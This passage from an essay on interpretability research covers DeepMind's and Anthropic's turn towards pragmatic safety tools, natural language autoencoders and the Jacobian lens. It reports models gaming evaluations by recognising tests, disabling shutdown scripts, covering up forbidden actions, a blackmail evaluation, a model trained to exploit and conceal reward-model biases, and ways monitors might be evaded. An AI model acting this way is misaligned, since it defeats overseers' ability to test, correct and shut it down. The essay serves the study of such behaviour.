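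His optimism rested largely on bottom-up results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features form circuits. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that researchers had found only a few circuits out of perhaps millions.

Amodei hoped that interpretability would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but his practical goal requires much less, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without being able to explain how the brain works.

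### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Nanda had already changed his mind by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. He hoped instead that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, alongside other safety methods.

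The team gave several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, including deception and gaming of tests. Advanced AI might arrive within two to five years, so the team particularly valued work that would be useful by then. It was also disappointed with progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left a significant error that showed no signs of going away, and self-repair made it harder to interpret experiments that removed parts of a model. Current models also reason at length and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated.

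Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few features. The team now thinks reconstruction error was a poor measure of progress, because nobody knew what a given reduction in it would allow them to do. It learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent. It still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

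The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of prompts to make a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoder features did no better than this vector.

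A top-down method succeeded here, and it required little understanding of how Sonnet recognises a test. The vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened in this case but says researchers should check for it.

Another investigation used the model's written reasoning and changes to its prompt, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally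 resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

### The defence of full reverse-engineering

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his own opinion rather than OpenAI's, defended the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

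Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards full understanding. One test is to replace a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations, then check whether the model still performs as well. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement, but it also means that reconstruction by replacement has so far succeeded only on the weaker tests. Goodfire's later simulations of single neurons are a small step towards the test he describes.

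Gao's best evidence is the work on sparse models. Each attention head in GPT-2's name circuit has 64 channels, whereas a circuit in a sparse model can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The method itself cannot scale to the most capable models, but Gao hopes that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He also concedes that fully understanding networks "might not even be possible".

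One commenter replied that AI systems contain more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, much as Lillicrap and Kording had argued. Looking up only the relevant part does not solve the problem, because a fully reliable answer would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong. The commenter had once hoped that approximate arguments could be enough, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer had weakened that hope.

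Another commenter defended Gao's aim, arguing that developers who train or select models using an internal signal also favour models that hide it. Researchers who understood the mechanism could correct the cause of a problem, and their method might be harder to evade.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's announcement, argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and linked to the AI Frontiers essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The DeepMind team thinks some researchers should continue with open-ended work, but expects too many to choose it because it is so appealing.

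### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had begun to study models at "different levels of abstraction".

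Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers needed to find out why. Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning was also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore need monitors that read activations directly.

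Difficulty was also a factor. Lindsey says that completely describing a model's mechanisms has proved hard, while translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic has begun to base production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's main method of this kind. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder rewrites an activation as text:

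1. Researchers record an activation $h$ from one layer of the model, typically about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads those paragraphs without seeing the activation and produces an estimate, $\hat{h}$. This copy has only the layers up to the one under study.
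4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates and rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to good ones.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Another Claude model writes these summaries.

The score for reconstruction is

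$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average.

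Text can score well on this measure without being true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, for example by hiding information in word choice. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

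The descriptions still contain many false statements. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and checks them by other means.

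### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the word was changed to "champagne". The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

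In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which is a bottom-up method, supported the idea from the descriptions that the model had relied on its own answer. Features for "ends in 91" from the original problem had more influence than features for "ends in 92" from the tool.

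The researchers also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. They took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. When they instead replaced the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. So the description captured something that affects the output, but the activation rebuilt from it could not reliably replace the original.

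A second edit is better evidence, because the new wording did not name the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common. However, the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

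### Tests the model does not mention

The audit also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a possible test but did not mention this in its response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as a sign of test awareness if the description for any of those tokens referred to a test. Nobody can directly observe what the model represents about its situation, so they checked whether this measure changed when it should.

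Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as showing awareness of being tested, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards this awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

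The measure did badly on one important evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but the descriptions showed no sign of a test even for tokens next to the model's own remarks about one. A model may therefore be aware that it is being tested even when this tool finds no sign of it.

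### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also ran a benchmark with a known answer, in which an AI agent had to investigate a model and find the root cause of its odd behaviour. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this.

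Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found this described as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the task. They produced features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea that connected them.

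The advantage had limits. When agents could search only the early training documents, they found the invented study almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing. The tool also did not significantly increase the number of separate biases that agents found. A version that read a later layer did not mention reward models, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could have missed the cause. On simpler tests, some gains from training were small. For instance, accuracy on a classification task for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

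The method also uses a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders and probes need much less compute.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens also turns activations into words, but with less computation. Unlike the logit lens, it roughly accounts for what the remaining layers do. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If raising one input by 0.1 raises an output by 0.2, that entry is 2. Researchers calculate these tables at many positions in many texts, then average them into a single fixed table for each layer. Applying that table to an activation gives a list of words for the concepts the model represents at that point. The average can be noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey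 (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into groups, make a table for each group and give little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their tests, this found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Top-down, bottom-up or neither

Natural language autoencoders don't fit either approach well. *LatentQA*, an earlier paper on training a model to answer questions about activations, treats that task as an extension of top-down work with probes. Anthropic's method also reads the joint activity of a whole layer, as proponents of the Hopfieldian view recommend. But top-down researchers choose a concept and then look for it, whereas nobody told the verbalizer to look for Russian. In that respect the method resembles a sparse autoencoder, though it does not divide the activation into parts.

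| Tool | What researchers start with | What it reveals about how parts interact |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | A chosen concept | Nothing |
| Natural language autoencoder | Any activation | Nothing |
| Jacobian lens | Any activation | An average effect of later layers |
| Attribution graph | The active features on one prompt | Which features influenced which others |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show what algorithm a model uses or which part of an activation led to a description. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions might include its own inferences. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the field's practical turn, argues that such tools therefore fail as explanations and are risky as monitors, because they can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The auditing results show that these tools are still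 useful for suggesting what to investigate.

These tools rebuild an activation at one layer and one moment, not a whole model from its parts, so their success neither supports nor refutes constructionism. They come closest to reconstruction by comprehension, because a person can read the result. But even a description of every activation would show only what the model represented and would not explain how one state led to the next.

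Anthropic also still studies models through their parts. Writing in *Circuits Updates* in June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons, chosen partly by their Jacobian lens readings, to show that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

### Why the teams changed course

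Urgency, cost and difficulty all contributed to these decisions, but they differ in how much they tell us about whether reconstruction is possible. Urgency is no evidence either way, because if models are already attacking real systems, a method that helps this year is worth more than a better one that arrives in 2035. Cost tells us only slightly more, since a method can be too expensive for a company to use and still give the right answer.

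The difficulty of full reverse-engineering is more relevant. Both teams wanted it to work and had put a lot of work into it, so their disappointment is fairly good evidence that current methods will not completely explain a leading model within the next few years. But the obstacles they describe are specific to particular methods. For example, the error left by sparse autoencoders may result from a poor choice of parts, as Bushnaq and Cammarata argue in different ways.

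Neither team reported that reconstruction is impossible. Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment. It suggested that networks have some clear structure, which contains the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. If so, useful partial explanations are possible, but a complete one would be too long for a person to use. The team described this as its overall impression and had not tested it.

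The two decisions are also not independent. Lindsey commented on drafts of both Google DeepMind's announcement and Gao's reply, and Nanda commented on Gao's draft. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire have moved in the opposite direction.
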